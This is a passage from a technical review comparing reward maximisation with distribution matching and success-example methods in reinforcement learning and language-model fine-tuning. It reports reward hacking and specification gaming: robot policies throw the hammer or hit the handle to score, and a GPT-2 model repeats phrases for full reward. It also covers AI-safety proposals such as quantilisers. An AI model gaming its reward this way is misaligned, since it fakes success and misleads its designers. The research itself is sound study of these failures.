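Eysenbach and colleagues tested RCE on seven simulated manipulation tasks. In five, a robot arm opens a drawer, pushes a puck, lifts an object, closes a box or moves an object into a bin. In the other two, a robot hand opens a door or hammers a nail. Each method received 200 success examples per task and no rewards. The tasks' reward measures, such as how far the drawer moved, served only to score the results.

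Most of the competing methods first learn a reward from the examples and then maximise it. The exception, SQIL, gives a reward of 1 to every example and 0 to everything the agent does itself. RCE did best on all seven tasks. None of the competing methods made any progress on the bin or the hammer, and SQIL, the strongest of them, made progress only on the two easiest tasks. All of them could solve a very simple reaching task, so they were working at a basic level.

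The number of examples RCE needed varied by task. It did about as well with 100 examples on a reaching task, 20 on pushing and one on the drawer.

Three details in the appendix make the result less clear-cut. Eysenbach and colleagues trained RCE with targets that used states ten steps ahead as well as one, which helped substantially on the pushing and drawer tasks, but they did not do the same for SQIL. For the bin task, they changed how RCE combines the predictions of two classifiers, which also helped substantially. The success examples for the door and hammer tasks came from the ends of recorded human demonstrations, so someone had already recorded the demonstrations that success examples are supposed to make unnecessary.

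They then tried three tasks in which the agent sees only images. RCE learned to reach for objects in random positions and for objects of random sizes, while the competing methods learned more slowly. Only RCE made progress on clearing the table. The random-size result is the best evidence that an agent can learn something more general than a list of target pictures, though the task is mechanically simple.

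Eysenbach and colleagues report two limitations of RCE. Neither RCE nor any competing method could learn image-based versions of the original seven tasks. The classifier's predictions are also poorly calibrated, which matters little for choosing between actions but makes them unreliable estimates of the robot's chance of succeeding.

RCE also fails when the examples are drawn from whole demonstrations. This makes sense because a state from halfway through a demonstration, with the hammer still on the table, then counts as success. SQIL was designed for demonstrations, but it also did worse with them than with examples of the finished task. Ablett and colleagues later found that adding demonstrations to success examples lowered their method's peak performance. They suspect reward hacking, because the agent gets as much reward for reaching an intermediate state as for finishing.

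### The retest and the search problem

Ablett and colleagues compared the methods again on 19 simulated tasks, including variants of the seven above, and SQIL almost always beat RCE. They also ran the original RCE code unmodified, and it did no better than their own version. SQIL may have done so poorly in the first comparison partly because it lacked the ten-step lookahead. The retest casts doubt on the advantage of RCE's loss, but not on the value of success examples, since SQIL learned from the same examples.

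Their main concern was the dishwasher problem. Their method, VPACE, adds examples of simple skills (reaching, grasping, lifting and releasing) and has the agent practise these between attempts at the main task. The extra variety led the agent to value some unfamiliar states, such as holding two blocks at once, more highly than the finished task. VPACE therefore penalises value predictions that exceed the average for the success examples.

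On the real arm, VPACE learned to open the drawer in about 100 minutes and the door in about 200, while SQIL alone learned neither. More surprisingly, an agent that practised the same way but received only the true reward for success never accomplished the main task in either of two hard simulated settings, restacking blocks and inserting a block into a slot with less than a millimetre of clearance. Examples probably help because they give the agent successful states to learn from before it has earned any reward.

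A success classifier may still not guide the agent towards those states, because, like GAIL, it can score every unfinished state close to zero. In *MURAL*, Li, Gupta and colleagues (2021) instead score a state by comparing how easily a classifier could be trained to call it a success with how easily it could be trained to call it a failure. Both are easy for a state unlike any in the data, so it scores about one half and the agent has a reason to go there, while a familiar failure scores low because only the failure label fits. Li and colleagues report that this method solves navigation and manipulation tasks that were difficult or impossible for earlier methods.

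Examples of finished states don't show how the agent should reach them. In simulated door and hammer tasks, some VPACE policies scored well by hitting the door handle without grasping it, or by throwing the hammer. Ablett and colleagues say these actions exploit flaws in the simulator and would almost certainly damage real equipment. They got more skilful behaviour from the same examples by having the policy command small hand movements instead of absolute positions.

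### Goals in words, judged from pictures

Recent work often replaces the set of examples with a sentence. A *vision-language model*, which takes images and text as input, then judges whether what the robot did fits the sentence. In *GoalLadder* (Zakharov and Whiteson, 2025), the designer writes an instruction such as "open the drawer", and the agent finds an image of success in its own experience. After an episode, the model compares a few images from that episode with the best candidate so far, and GoalLadder adds any that look closer to the goal to a list of up to ten candidates. Because the model makes mistakes, GoalLadder compares the candidates repeatedly and rates them with a version of the Elo system used for chess players. The agent's reward is its closeness to the top-rated image, measured by a separate network that learns to compress what the agent sees.

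Across seven simulated tasks, GoalLadder succeeded about 95% of the time, compared with 45% for the best competitor. On the five robot tasks, it used about 4,500 queries to the model on average, while an older method needed about 15,000 comparisons, even though those comparisons came from the true reward. On the drawer task, GoalLadder also beat an agent trained on the benchmark's hand-written reward. That agent sometimes learned to reach the drawer but not to pull it open. This result is direct evidence that stating the outcome can avoid a fault in a reward, though it comes from one task and three random seeds.

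Zakharov and Whiteson acknowledge that the goal has to be visible in a single image and that looking similar does not always mean being close to success. GoalLadder also loses some of the generality of success examples, because the agent pursues one image at a time even though a sentence can describe many outcomes.

Words alone may not be enough for the judge, either. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, asked a vision-language model whether a robot had closed a tap. It was right 42% of the time from the current picture, and 100% of the time when it also saw pictures of the starting scene and the finished task. Even then, the model recognised every success only if the arm was in roughly the same position as in an expert's video. With the arm elsewhere, it recognised 20% of successes, although nothing blocked the view.

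Liu and colleagues therefore show the model only the most recognisable moment of each promising attempt. Their robots learned 12 simulated and 3 real tasks from scratch without a true reward, and did better than robots trained with several specialised reward models. A video generator fine-tuned on a few expert videos produces the pictures of success, so the method still needs some demonstrations.

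Another approach uses the agent's own attempts as the examples. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, label each finished attempt as a success or a failure and train a model to predict at every step whether the attempt will succeed. As in RCE, each prediction is trained to match the next one, so the final label influences the predictions for earlier steps. Unlike RCE, the method needs a label for every attempt, but it also learns from failures. The reward is the predicted probability minus 1. Because this is never positive, the agent can't gain reward by delaying, which Durugkar and colleagues suspected was happening in FAIRL. Updating the model as the robot improved raised success on real tasks by 20–26%. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) also uses past attempts,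 adding a reward for staying close to successful ones and away from failures. This speeds up learning without changing the best policy, at least where actions have predictable effects.

Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of these judges in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*. They surveyed 114 methods, which take the goal as a sentence, an image, a demonstration or a structured description, and ran 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. The evaluators were best at judging final outcomes. When several attempts at a task differed in how much they completed, the best evaluators picked the most complete one at least three quarters of the time, while chance would give less than half. None could reliably follow gains and setbacks during an attempt. This supports Liu and colleagues' decision to ask for one verdict per attempt instead of a score at every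 step.

Mistakes were hardest to catch when the robot moved competently but used the wrong object or put it in the wrong place. In the tests for wrong objects, wrong places and motions without effect, three of the evaluators scored at least half of the failed attempts as high as a typical completed one. An evaluator that doesn't check the instruction can score a misplaced cup as progress. Liang and colleagues also found that no evaluator could report that the camera had missed the decisive part of the scene, although more than a third of the single camera views gave incomplete evidence. When the view showed none of the task, most evaluators that compared pairs of images still reported progress.

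## The objection that a target distribution is a reward in another form

Each of those evaluators turns a sentence or a picture into a number, and training pushes the robot to raise that number, which is hard to tell apart from using a reward. A similar objection applies to target distributions. If one can rewrite every target as a reward, a designer who would have written the wrong reward can just as easily write the wrong target, so giving up rewards would not remove the error. The mathematics behind this objection is short, and much of it comes from researchers who favour matching.

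### From a reward to a target and back

Suppose an agent can move freely among three rooms, which pay rewards of 2, 1 and 0 per step. To turn these rewards into a target distribution, raise e to the power of each reward, which makes every number positive, and divide by the total, Z, so that the results add up to one:

$$p(s) = \frac{e^{r(s)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_s e^{r(s)}$$

The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so Z is 11.11 and the target is (0.665, 0.245, 0.090). Taking logarithms of those shares reverses the conversion and gives −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41, which are the original rewards minus 2.41. In a task with no fixed end, subtracting the same amount from every state's reward doesn't change which policy is best.

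Errors in the reward function carry over to the target distribution. If the designer mistakenly gives the worst room a reward of 1 instead of 0, its share of the target rises from 0.09 to 0.21.

Ma, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via f-Advantage Regression*, work out what matching such a target amounts to. Since ln p(s) equals r(s) − ln Z, the divergence splits into three parts:

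$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{agent}\,\|\,\text{target}) = \ln Z - \sum_s \text{agent}(s)\,r(s) - H(\text{agent})$$

The sum is the agent's average reward. H is the *entropy* of the visitation distribution, −Σ agent(s) ln agent(s), which is zero for an agent that stays in one state and highest for one that divides its time evenly. The policy can't affect ln Z, so minimising KL(agent‖target) is the same as maximising average reward plus entropy. For three agents in the three rooms, the numbers are:

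| | Average reward | Entropy | Reward plus entropy | KL(agent‖target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always in the best room | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.41 |
| Matches the target | 1.58 | 0.83 | 2.41 | 0 |
| Equal time in each room | 1 | 1.10 | 2.10 | 0.31 |

The agent that never leaves the best room ranks first by reward but last by divergence, behind even an agent that ignores the rewards. The reward and the target put the same relative value on each room, but optimising them leads to different behaviour.

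How much the two agents' behaviour differs depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying all three rewards by ten changes nothing for an agent that maximises reward, but the target becomes roughly (0.99995, 0.00005, 0), and an agent that matches it hardly ever leaves the best room. A designer who writes a target therefore has to choose this scale, while one who writes a reward for an ordinary maximiser can ignore it.

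Ma and colleagues use the identity to justify GoFAR, an algorithm that learns to reach goals from a fixed set of recordings without making any attempts of its own. They picture the target as the behaviour of an expert who can teleport to the goal. The learner has to obey physics, so it imitates the expert as closely as it can. Because the learner can't act, it can't measure where its policy would go, so GoFAR replaces the divergence with a bound that it can compute from the recordings. The bound consists of a reward and a penalty for straying from the recorded behaviour.

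GoFAR can get that reward in two ways. It can use a discriminator to estimate how much more likely each state is under the target than in the recordings, or, if the recordings already contain rewards, it can use those directly. Either way, the program turns the target into a reward before it trains the policy.

GoFAR still works well. Ma and colleagues found that it learned to turn a valve to different angles on a real three-fingered robot hand, while none of the competing methods made meaningful progress. But those methods were given the same goals, so GoFAR's advantage came from a better way of learning to reach them.

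### The conversion in the case for matching

Agarwal and colleagues, who hope to avoid reward misspecification by doing without rewards, prove a version of the same identity and work out which rewards correspond to some familiar targets. A Gaussian target, a bell curve centred on the goal, corresponds to a reward of minus the squared straight-line distance to the goal. A Laplacian target, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, corresponds to minus the sum of the distances to the goal along each axis.

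This complicates Agarwal and colleagues' broader claim, because guiding an agent by straight-line distance can leave it stuck against a wall when the only door is in the other direction. A designer who draws a bell curve around the goal gives the agent the same guidance without writing a reward. The entropy term helps, since an agent that benefits from spreading out has a reason to leave the wall, and the paper presents the result as a way to combine distance rewards with efficient exploration. But the target the designer chose still pulls the agent towards the wall.

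The two approaches are even closer when the target is a single exact goal. If f′(∞) is finite, the gradient in *f*-policy gradients is the ordinary gradient for a reward of 1 at the goal, multiplied by f′(p(g)) − f′(∞), the derivative from the proof of Theorem 5.1. For KL(target‖agent), this factor is −1/p(g), where p(g) is the share of time the agent spends at the goal. The factor is negative because training lowers the divergence. It is −10 when p(g) is 0.1 and −1.25 when p(g) is 0.8. This changes the size of the update but not its direction, so matching in this case amounts to reward maximisation with a variable step size.

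Learning from success examples also involves an implicit reward. Eysenbach and colleagues note that, in the case their convergence proof covers, RCE in effect maximises a reward proportional to the probability that a state counts as solved. They don't know how to compute this reward, so the designer doesn't have to write a formula but also can't check one. Someone reading a hand-written reward function for a vacuum robot might notice that it rewards dumping dirt. With RCE, the corresponding mistake would be hidden in the choice of example pictures.

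### Is a changing signal still a reward?

Agarwal and colleagues reply that the weight in their gradient isn't a reward, because it changes whenever the policy does. Their maze tests showed that this difference matters in practice, but it doesn't answer the objection about specification. For KL(agent‖target), the part of the weight that changes is ln agent(s), which the program estimates from the agent's behaviour. The designer supplies ln target(s), which stays fixed throughout training and enters the objective as a reward would. If the designer puts the target's peak in the wrong place, the changing part won't correct it.

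### Tasks that no fixed reward can express

A more ambitious reply is that rewards can't express every task, so a designer sometimes needs another way to specify one. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider a designer who wants a reward that will get a learning agent to do a task. The reward must be *Markov*, meaning that it depends only on the latest step. The task can be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of runs. They prove that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

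In one of their examples, a robot on a grid must always move in the same direction, and any of the four directions will do. Another has two states and two actions, and the agent must choose a different action in each state. Any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes the two unacceptable ones optimal. Under such a reward, each action belongs to an optimal policy in each state, so the two actions are equally good there, and an agent that chooses the same action in both states does just as well.

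Such tasks are common. For each setting they tried, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no reward that made exactly those policies optimal. More sets lacked such a reward when the acceptable policies were less alike. Abel and colleagues also provide an efficient algorithm that constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists, so Alice can at least find out in advance.

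*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that these limits apply to rewards defined on the environment's own states, and that one of the counterexamples depends on two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. A designer can sometimes avoid the limits by adding memory to the state. For instance, if the grid robot's state includes its last move, a reward of 1 for repeating that move expresses the task.

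Target distributions probably do no better on these examples. Abel and colleagues mention matching a target as another way to define a task, but leave it to future work. In their two-state task, if the actions don't affect how much time the agent spends in each state, a target over states can't distinguish between the four policies. A target over state-action pairs can, but an f-divergence from it is a sum with a separate term for each state, so the argument against the reward also applies to the target. The expressivity results show that rewards are limited, but they don't show that targets avoid the same limits.

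### The wider class of convex objectives

A better argument that matching differs from maximising rests on a result about a broader class of problems. Under a fixed reward, the agent's score is a weighted sum of its shares of time, so doubling its time in a room doubles the reward it gets there. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) studies problems in which the objective can be any convex function of those shares. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of an agent acting in an environment.) The class includes minimising KL(agent‖target). The paper proves that some problems in the class have no equivalent fixed reward.

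In the three-room example, if a fixed reward is highest in one room, the agent does best by staying there, and if it is equal in all three, every division of time earns the same. No fixed reward therefore makes (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) the only optimal division. The rewards 2, 1 and 0 lead to that division only when the agent also earns the entropy bonus. More generally, every reward has a deterministic optimal policy, while an objective such as entropy may require randomness.

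This refutes the strongest form of the objection, that matching a target distribution is the same as maximising a fixed reward. Zahavy and colleagues still argue that reward is enough, provided it can change during training. They treat the problem as a game between two players, one that sets the rewards and one that trains a policy on them with an ordinary algorithm.

For KL(agent‖target), the reward of each state can be set to ln target(s) minus the natural log of the average share of time that all earlier policies have spent there. Suppose those averages are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 for the three rooms. The rewards are then −0.18, 0.89 and −0.11, so the next policy goes to the second room, which raises that room's average and lowers its reward. When the averages match the target, all three rewards are zero. Lee and colleagues had already used this approach in 2019, averaging over their exploring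 agent's past policies to stop it from oscillating.

A standard reward-maximising algorithm can match the target distribution, as long as something keeps adjusting the reward. The adjustments follow from the target and the agent's record, so the designer doesn't have to make them, but also can't use them to find out that the target was wrong.

Eysenbach and colleagues reach a similar game from a different starting point. Their examples are consistent with many rewards, so they imagine an adversary who picks the one under which the agent does worst. They prove that the best policy against this adversary minimises the squared Hellinger distance, another f-divergence, between the agent's visitation distribution and the distribution of success examples. In this case, matching is the cautious way to maximise a reward that is only partly known. This is probably the most interesting result of the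 conversion, because it gives a reason to prefer matching that doesn't depend on abandoning rewards.

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) made the broadest comparison of ways to state an objective, in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*. They examined 17, including regularised reinforcement learning, which adds a term such as an entropy bonus to the reward, and linear temporal logic, which states goals as formulas with words such as "always" and "eventually". Each of these two can express tasks that the other can't. Subramani and colleagues argue that none of the 17 is both more expressive than the rest and straightforward to optimise with current techniques.

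They compare how each method ranks all policies, not just which policy it ranks first, because training often stops before it finds the best one. In the three-room example, KL(agent‖target) ranks an agent that wanders evenly among the rooms above one that never leaves the best room, while the reward ranks them in the opposite order.

### What the designer still has to supply

The vacuum cleaner is the best example for the claim that targets prevent mistakes, but it relies on a state that records only the condition of the floor. Because that state omits how much dirt the robot has collected, neither a target nor a reward that depends only on the state can specify the goal of collecting as much dirt as possible. If the state also includes a counter of the units of dirt collected, from 0 to 100, a designer can make the mistake of specifying that goal with a target. A reward of 1 for each unit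 on the counter converts into a target with 63% of its probability on a count of 100.

The conversion does fail if the counter has no upper limit, because Z, the sum of the exponentials, is then infinite and no target distribution corresponds to the reward. The probabilities in any target must add up to one, so they can't keep rising forever, and some count must be the most likely. In this narrow sense, a target can't specify that a higher count is always better.

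The same problem came up in a discussion of *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (johnswentworth, 2021), a post on the forum LessWrong. The post applies the conversion to *utility*, a number for how good an outcome is. An efficient code based on a model of the world describes likely outcomes in few bits. If the model makes outcomes with high utility likely, an agent that maximises utility also reduces the number of bits needed to describe the world.

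In the comments, Daniel Kokotajlo objected that a description can't be shorter than zero bits, so there must be a best possible outcome, whereas utilities such as the number of paperclips have no upper limit. johnswentworth replied that one can leave the probabilities unnormalised and track only how many more bits one outcome needs than another. That solves the mathematical problem, but it leaves a list of differences in utility, which is a reward. Real counters also have limits, and a target distribution for a counter that stops at a million would still put 63% of its probability on a million.

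The objection is therefore right that a designer has to specify a target and can specify it wrongly. But the choice between a target and a reward is more than a matter of notation. For an ordinary maximiser, the designer has to specify which states are better and by how much, but the reward's overall scale is free. A target also fixes how the agent should divide its time, and so whether it spreads out or settles in one place. With examples, the designer doesn't have to supply numbers, only states that someone has judged successful.

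People may well make fewer mistakes with some of these forms than with others, but we can't test this claim about people by converting one form into another or by proving what each can express.

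## The case that matching is safer than maximising

In 2022 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that an agent would do less damage by matching a target than by maximising a reward, even if both contained the same mistake by the designer. Millidge proposed turning the reward into a distribution over future states, using the exponential formula given earlier, and training the agent to match that distribution.

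A typical reward function, whether a person wrote it or a program learned it, is roughly right about most outcomes and badly wrong about a few, and the argument depends on this pattern. An agent that maximises the score will tend to find one of those few, because an outcome scored far above its true value is likely to rank highest. A matching agent spreads its time across all outcomes with decent scores. If there are many acceptable outcomes, they should together take up most of its time.

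Statisticians make a similar distinction between the mode of a distribution, its most likely outcome, and its *typical set*, the large group of outcomes that one tends to see. Suppose a coin lands heads nine times out of ten. The most likely sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, but this happens only about once in 38,000 attempts. Nearly all attempts give a mixture with roughly 90 heads. An agent that seeks the most likely sequence produces 100 heads every time, while one that matches the distribution produces the usual mixtures. Millidge expects aiming for the typical set to be much safer than aiming for the mode when the reward is imperfect.

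### One wrong score

Suppose three outcomes have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, but the designer mistakenly gives the worst one a score of 3. The exponentials of the scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 20.09, and dividing each by their sum gives the target distribution (0.245, 0.090, 0.665). A maximiser always chooses the worst outcome and earns a true reward of 0, while a matcher chooses it about 67% of the time and earns 0.58 on average.

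So matching reduces the damage, but not by enough to call the agent safe. An agent that ignored the scores and chose at random would pick the bad outcome only a third of the time. If a single bad outcome would be catastrophic, a matcher that makes five independent choices has a 0.4% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

Matching also has a cost when the scores are right. As in the three-room example, the matcher still picks the worst outcome 9% of the time. How much protection the designer gets, and at what cost, depends on the scale of the scores:

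| | Picks the bad outcome (wrong score) | Average true reward (wrong score) | Average true reward (correct scores) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matcher, scores × 0.1 | 37% | 0.97 | 1.07 |
| Matcher, scores × 1 | 67% | 0.58 | 1.58 |
| Matcher, scores × 10 | 99.995% | 0.0001 | 2.00 |
| Maximiser | 100% | 0 | 2 |

With the original scale, the matcher earns more than the maximiser on average only if the chance of this mistake is above about 42%.

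The three-outcome example is a hard test for Millidge's argument, which relies on there being many acceptable outcomes. Suppose instead that 1,000 acceptable outcomes score 2 and one bad outcome scores 3. The maximiser still chooses the bad outcome every time, but the matcher now chooses it only 0.3% of the time.

But the protection weakens quickly as the error grows. If the bad outcome scores 10, the matcher chooses it 75% of the time, because every extra point multiplies its weight by 2.7. The protection also fails if one mistake raises the scores of many bad outcomes at once, such as all the ways of hiding dirt under furniture.

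Millidge also argues that the entropy bonus that comes with minimising KL(agent‖target) should lead an agent to avoid many of the catastrophes people fear from advanced AI. The bonus gives the agent a reason to keep its future varied, and these catastrophes are low in entropy. A universe full of paperclips, for example, is much the same everywhere.

But the bonus is for visiting many states, regardless of how orderly each one is. An agent that broke something different every day would have higher entropy than one that kept a floor clean. The bonus also gives an agent a reason to keep its options open, perhaps by gathering resources. Millidge notes that matching is closely related to *empowerment*, an objective that favours influence over one's own future, and this relationship could count against the proposal.

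### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had already proposed another alternative to maximising, the *quantiliser*. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantiliser starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top few per cent.

Suppose a person would choose among 1,000 actions with equal probability, and the utility function wrongly ranks a disastrous one first. A maximiser takes the disastrous action every time. A quantiliser that picks at random from the top 10% takes it once in 100 choices on average, and one that picks from the top 1% takes it once in 10. Picking from the top 10% makes any action at most ten times as likely as under the base distribution. Taylor proves from this that the expected cost is at most ten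 times that of following the base distribution, whatever the costs are.

Unlike Millidge's matcher, a quantiliser uses only the ranking of the actions, so once the disastrous action ranks highest, it doesn't matter whether it scores 3 or 3 million. The protection comes from the base distribution, which has to make disasters rare. If the three outcomes above are equally likely under the base distribution, a quantiliser that samples from the top half also picks the bad one 67% of the time.

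MIRI acknowledges this dependence and adds that quantilisers do badly in repeated games. An agent that picks from the top eighth in each of two rounds can make a particular pair of actions 64 times as likely, instead of 8 times. Quantilisers also do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with deliberately wrong rewards. One rewarded a car for being far to the right when it was supposed to reach a finish line, and another rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward. The third used the score in a pinball game, where a player can earn points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilisers imitated only the human demonstrations with the highest scores.

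In all three tasks, the maximiser exploited the wrong reward and the quantilisers did better. But imitating all the demonstrations worked somewhat better than quantilising in the car and pinball tasks. A quantiliser clearly beat imitation only in the hopping task, by using the top 1% of them. Much of the safety therefore came from copying people, and the wrong reward usually didn't help.

Carey also shows that the guarantee requires a limit on how much the stated reward can *underestimate* an action. Without this limit, the quantiliser may discard excellent actions that the stated reward scores too low. Of the three tasks, only pinball met this condition, yet the quantilisers did best at hopping.

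### Active inference and the dark room

Active inference, a theory of perception and action associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, describes preferences as a probability distribution over observations. An animal that needs a body temperature of about 37°C assigns a high probability to observing that temperature and acts to make its observations match. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) places this theory among approaches that treat an agent as a model producing a range of behaviour rather than as a rule for choosing the best action.

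A well-known objection is that an agent trying to avoid surprising observations should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. The usual reply is that surprise depends on what the agent expects, and an animal that expects food and daylight would find an endless dark room very surprising. If the preferred distribution is 10% darkness and 90% daylight, an agent that never leaves the room has a KL(agent‖target) of 2.30 nats, while one that matches those proportions has a divergence of zero.

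The reply to the objection depends entirely on the preferred distribution. If a designer wrote 90% darkness into it by mistake, the matching agent would spend 90% of its time in the dark.

Matching a target distribution may also encourage an agent to explore. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2021 comparison in which Millidge and co-authors found that matching can produce curiosity without a separate bonus. When the target includes hidden causes of what the agent observes, part of the divergence from the target pushes the agent towards observations that reveal those causes, whereas maximising reward does not.

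### Why language models collapse

A language model gives a probability to every possible text, so it is already a distribution. In a common form of fine-tuning, a program scores the model's texts and training raises the average score. Korbak, Perez and Buckley point out that the best policy is then to write only the highest-scoring text, or texts if several tie.

Maximising reward would reduce variety even with perfect exploration and a reward that captured human preferences exactly. A chatbot that gave everyone the single best text ever written would be useless. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the loss of variety to the objective, though it acknowledges that wrong rewards contribute.

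Engineers usually prevent the collapse by subtracting a penalty, β × KL(agent‖original), for moving away from the original model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley show that the penalty turns maximising into matching. The best policy is now

$$\text{target}(x) = \frac{\text{original}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z}$$

and training minimises KL(agent‖target). They interpret this as Bayesian inference, the standard way of updating beliefs on evidence. The original model is the prior belief, the reward is the evidence, and the target is the updated belief. In his thesis, Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, concludes that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses this penalty, is a special case of distribution matching.

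The original model can greatly reduce the effect of a wrong score. In the three-outcome example, suppose the original model produces the bad outcome 1% of the time and divides the rest equally between the other two. With β = 1, the wrong score raises the share of the bad outcome to only 3.9%, compared with 67% without a prior. As with the quantiliser, most of the protection comes from starting with a distribution in which bad outcomes are rare.

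Korbak, Perez and Buckley also distinguish the failure of choosing the wrong target from that of approximating the right one badly. Their argument for matching is mainly about what happens after the designer has chosen a target. They acknowledge that a reward model learned from human judgements is only a proxy, and that a language model can exploit its errors.

### Nonsense with a perfect score

Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues compared matching with maximising on GPT-2 small, a language model with 117 million parameters. In six of their ten tasks, every text had to have a given property, such as containing the word "WikiLeaks", using a word from a list about science or expressing a positive sentiment. One method maximised a reward of 1 for each text with the property, and another added the KL penalty. The matching methods minimised KL(target‖agent), where the target was the distribution closest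 to the original model among those in which every text has the property.

For "WikiLeaks", the results were as follows, with the better of the two matching methods in the last row:

| | Texts with the word | KL(agent‖original) | Variety of words within a text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | almost none | 0 | 0.86 |
| Reward only | 100% | 117.2 | 0.38 |
| Reward with KL penalty | 68% | 6.0 | 0.87 |
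| Matching | 77% | 7.5 | 0.88 |

The model that maximised the reward alone wrote a few words about WikiLeaks and then repeated "committee chair" until the text ended. When the required word was "amazing", it wrote strings such as "so amazing which so amazing it is amazing". Both texts earn the full reward because the reward doesn't depend on grammar or sense. The matching model stayed grammatical and coherent because its target included the original model's patterns of writing.

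But on the word lists and the sentiment tasks, only 49–60% of the matching model's texts had the required property, though its target called for all of them to have it. The model with the KL penalty reached 95–100% but moved further from the original model. The matching model stayed closer partly because it had not reached its target.

The other tasks set target proportions, such as having half of a set of biographies mention a woman. A reward that scores one text at a time cannot express this, because whether one biography should mention a woman depends on the others. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues therefore ran only the matching methods, which moved the model much closer to the target proportions. *MaD-RL* (2026) uses newer training methods to teach language models to match specified proportions of categories while also earning a reward for the task.

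### Matching rewards in reasoning models

Since 2025, researchers have applied matching to models that solve mathematics and programming problems. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, want a model to keep several ways of reaching a correct answer. They build on generative flow networks, which learn to produce objects in proportion to their reward. For each response x, FlowRL reduces

$$\big(\ln Z + \ln \text{agent}(x) - k\,r(x) - \ln \text{original}(x)\big)^2$$

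where k sets the scale of the reward. The expression is zero when the agent's probability equals original(x)·e^{k r(x)}/Z, so a model that brings it to zero for every response has matched the target. Nobody can add up the exponentials for all possible responses, so a small network learns to estimate Z. The full method also divides the log probabilities by the length of the response, which keeps long responses from destabilising training.

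Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GFlowRL*, examined whether that network helps. They replaced its estimate with random noise and found no loss of accuracy. Their own method, GFlowRL, estimates Z from the group of responses that training already collects for each question. The table compares these methods with PPO and with GRPO, a reward-maximising method that scores each response relative to others for the same question. The models have 7 billion parameters, and another language model judged the diversity of their solutions from 1 to 5:

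| | Accuracy on six maths tests | Codeforces programming rating | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.0% | 887 | – |
| PPO | 32.0% | 1403 | 1.15 |
| GRPO | 32.5% | 1314 | 1.21 |
| FlowRL | 35.6% | 1549 | 2.64 |
| FlowRL with noise for Z | 36.2% | – | – |
| GFlowRL | 40.9% | 1646 | 3.93 |

Some individual results differ from the averages. On one set of competition problems, FlowRL scored 54.5% and GRPO scored 64.5%. But the gains in diversity are large. GFlowRL also beat GRPO on a model with 235 billion parameters, by 83.4% to 82.4%, with fewer training steps.

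Matching may not have produced all these gains. If noise works as well as the learned Z, FlowRL's advantage can't come from normalising the target accurately. Liu, Xu and colleagues also gave FlowRL an artificial target with three peaks, and after 500 steps its samples were spread almost evenly and missed the peaks. Part of GFlowRL's advantage comes from limiting extreme updates, since removing that limit reduced performance by 3.9 percentage points.

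The scale of the reward, k, also matters for safety. FlowRL uses k = 15. If the original model finds two responses equally likely, and one has a standardised reward a point higher, FlowRL's target makes that one about 3.3 million times as likely as the other, ignoring the adjustment for length. A model that reached such a target would behave much like a maximiser. GFlowRL's accuracy varied only between 36.4% and 38.2% as k went from 1 to 15, even though the target changes greatly over that range. This may mean that training stopped well short of the targets.

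The maths experiments are good evidence that matching can preserve variety and improve accuracy. They don't test Millidge's claim about wrong rewards, because their reward checks whether the final answer is right.

Researchers also disagree about whether these methods reliably prevent collapse. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) warns that minimising KL(agent‖target) can still leave a model with one kind of solution, because the divergence in this direction only lightly penalises the agent for missing peaks in the target. The paper adds a term that compares the model's distribution with the target directly. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) attributes the loss of variety over long training to the target, which degrades as random errors accumulate. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) finds that fine-tuned models' outputs can become more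 uniform in meaning as the models get larger, and proposes preserving the original model's spread of meanings while changing how it responds.

### Learning the target from preferences

A designer can also learn the target from people's choices instead of deriving it from a reward. In *Alignment as Distribution Learning*, Yun, Kim and colleagues argue that the standard objective for human feedback favours degenerate models that always give the same response. They treat each choice between two responses as evidence about an ideal language model, and prove that three methods of learning from these choices approach that model as the amount of data grows. In their experiments, this approach matched or beat standard methods, and the method they call preference distillation did best.

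The proofs need an assumption about how people choose. In *Beyond RLHF* (2025), which develops the same approach, the probability that a person prefers response a to response b is

$$\Pr(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{\text{target}(a)}{\text{target}(a)+\text{target}(b)}$$

If three people in four prefer a to b, the ideal model writes a three times as often as b. That is reasonable when a and b are two styles of poem. But if a is the correct answer to a medical question and b is a common mistake, a model that matched this target perfectly would give the mistake a third as often as the correct answer.

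## The objection that examples do not determine a goal

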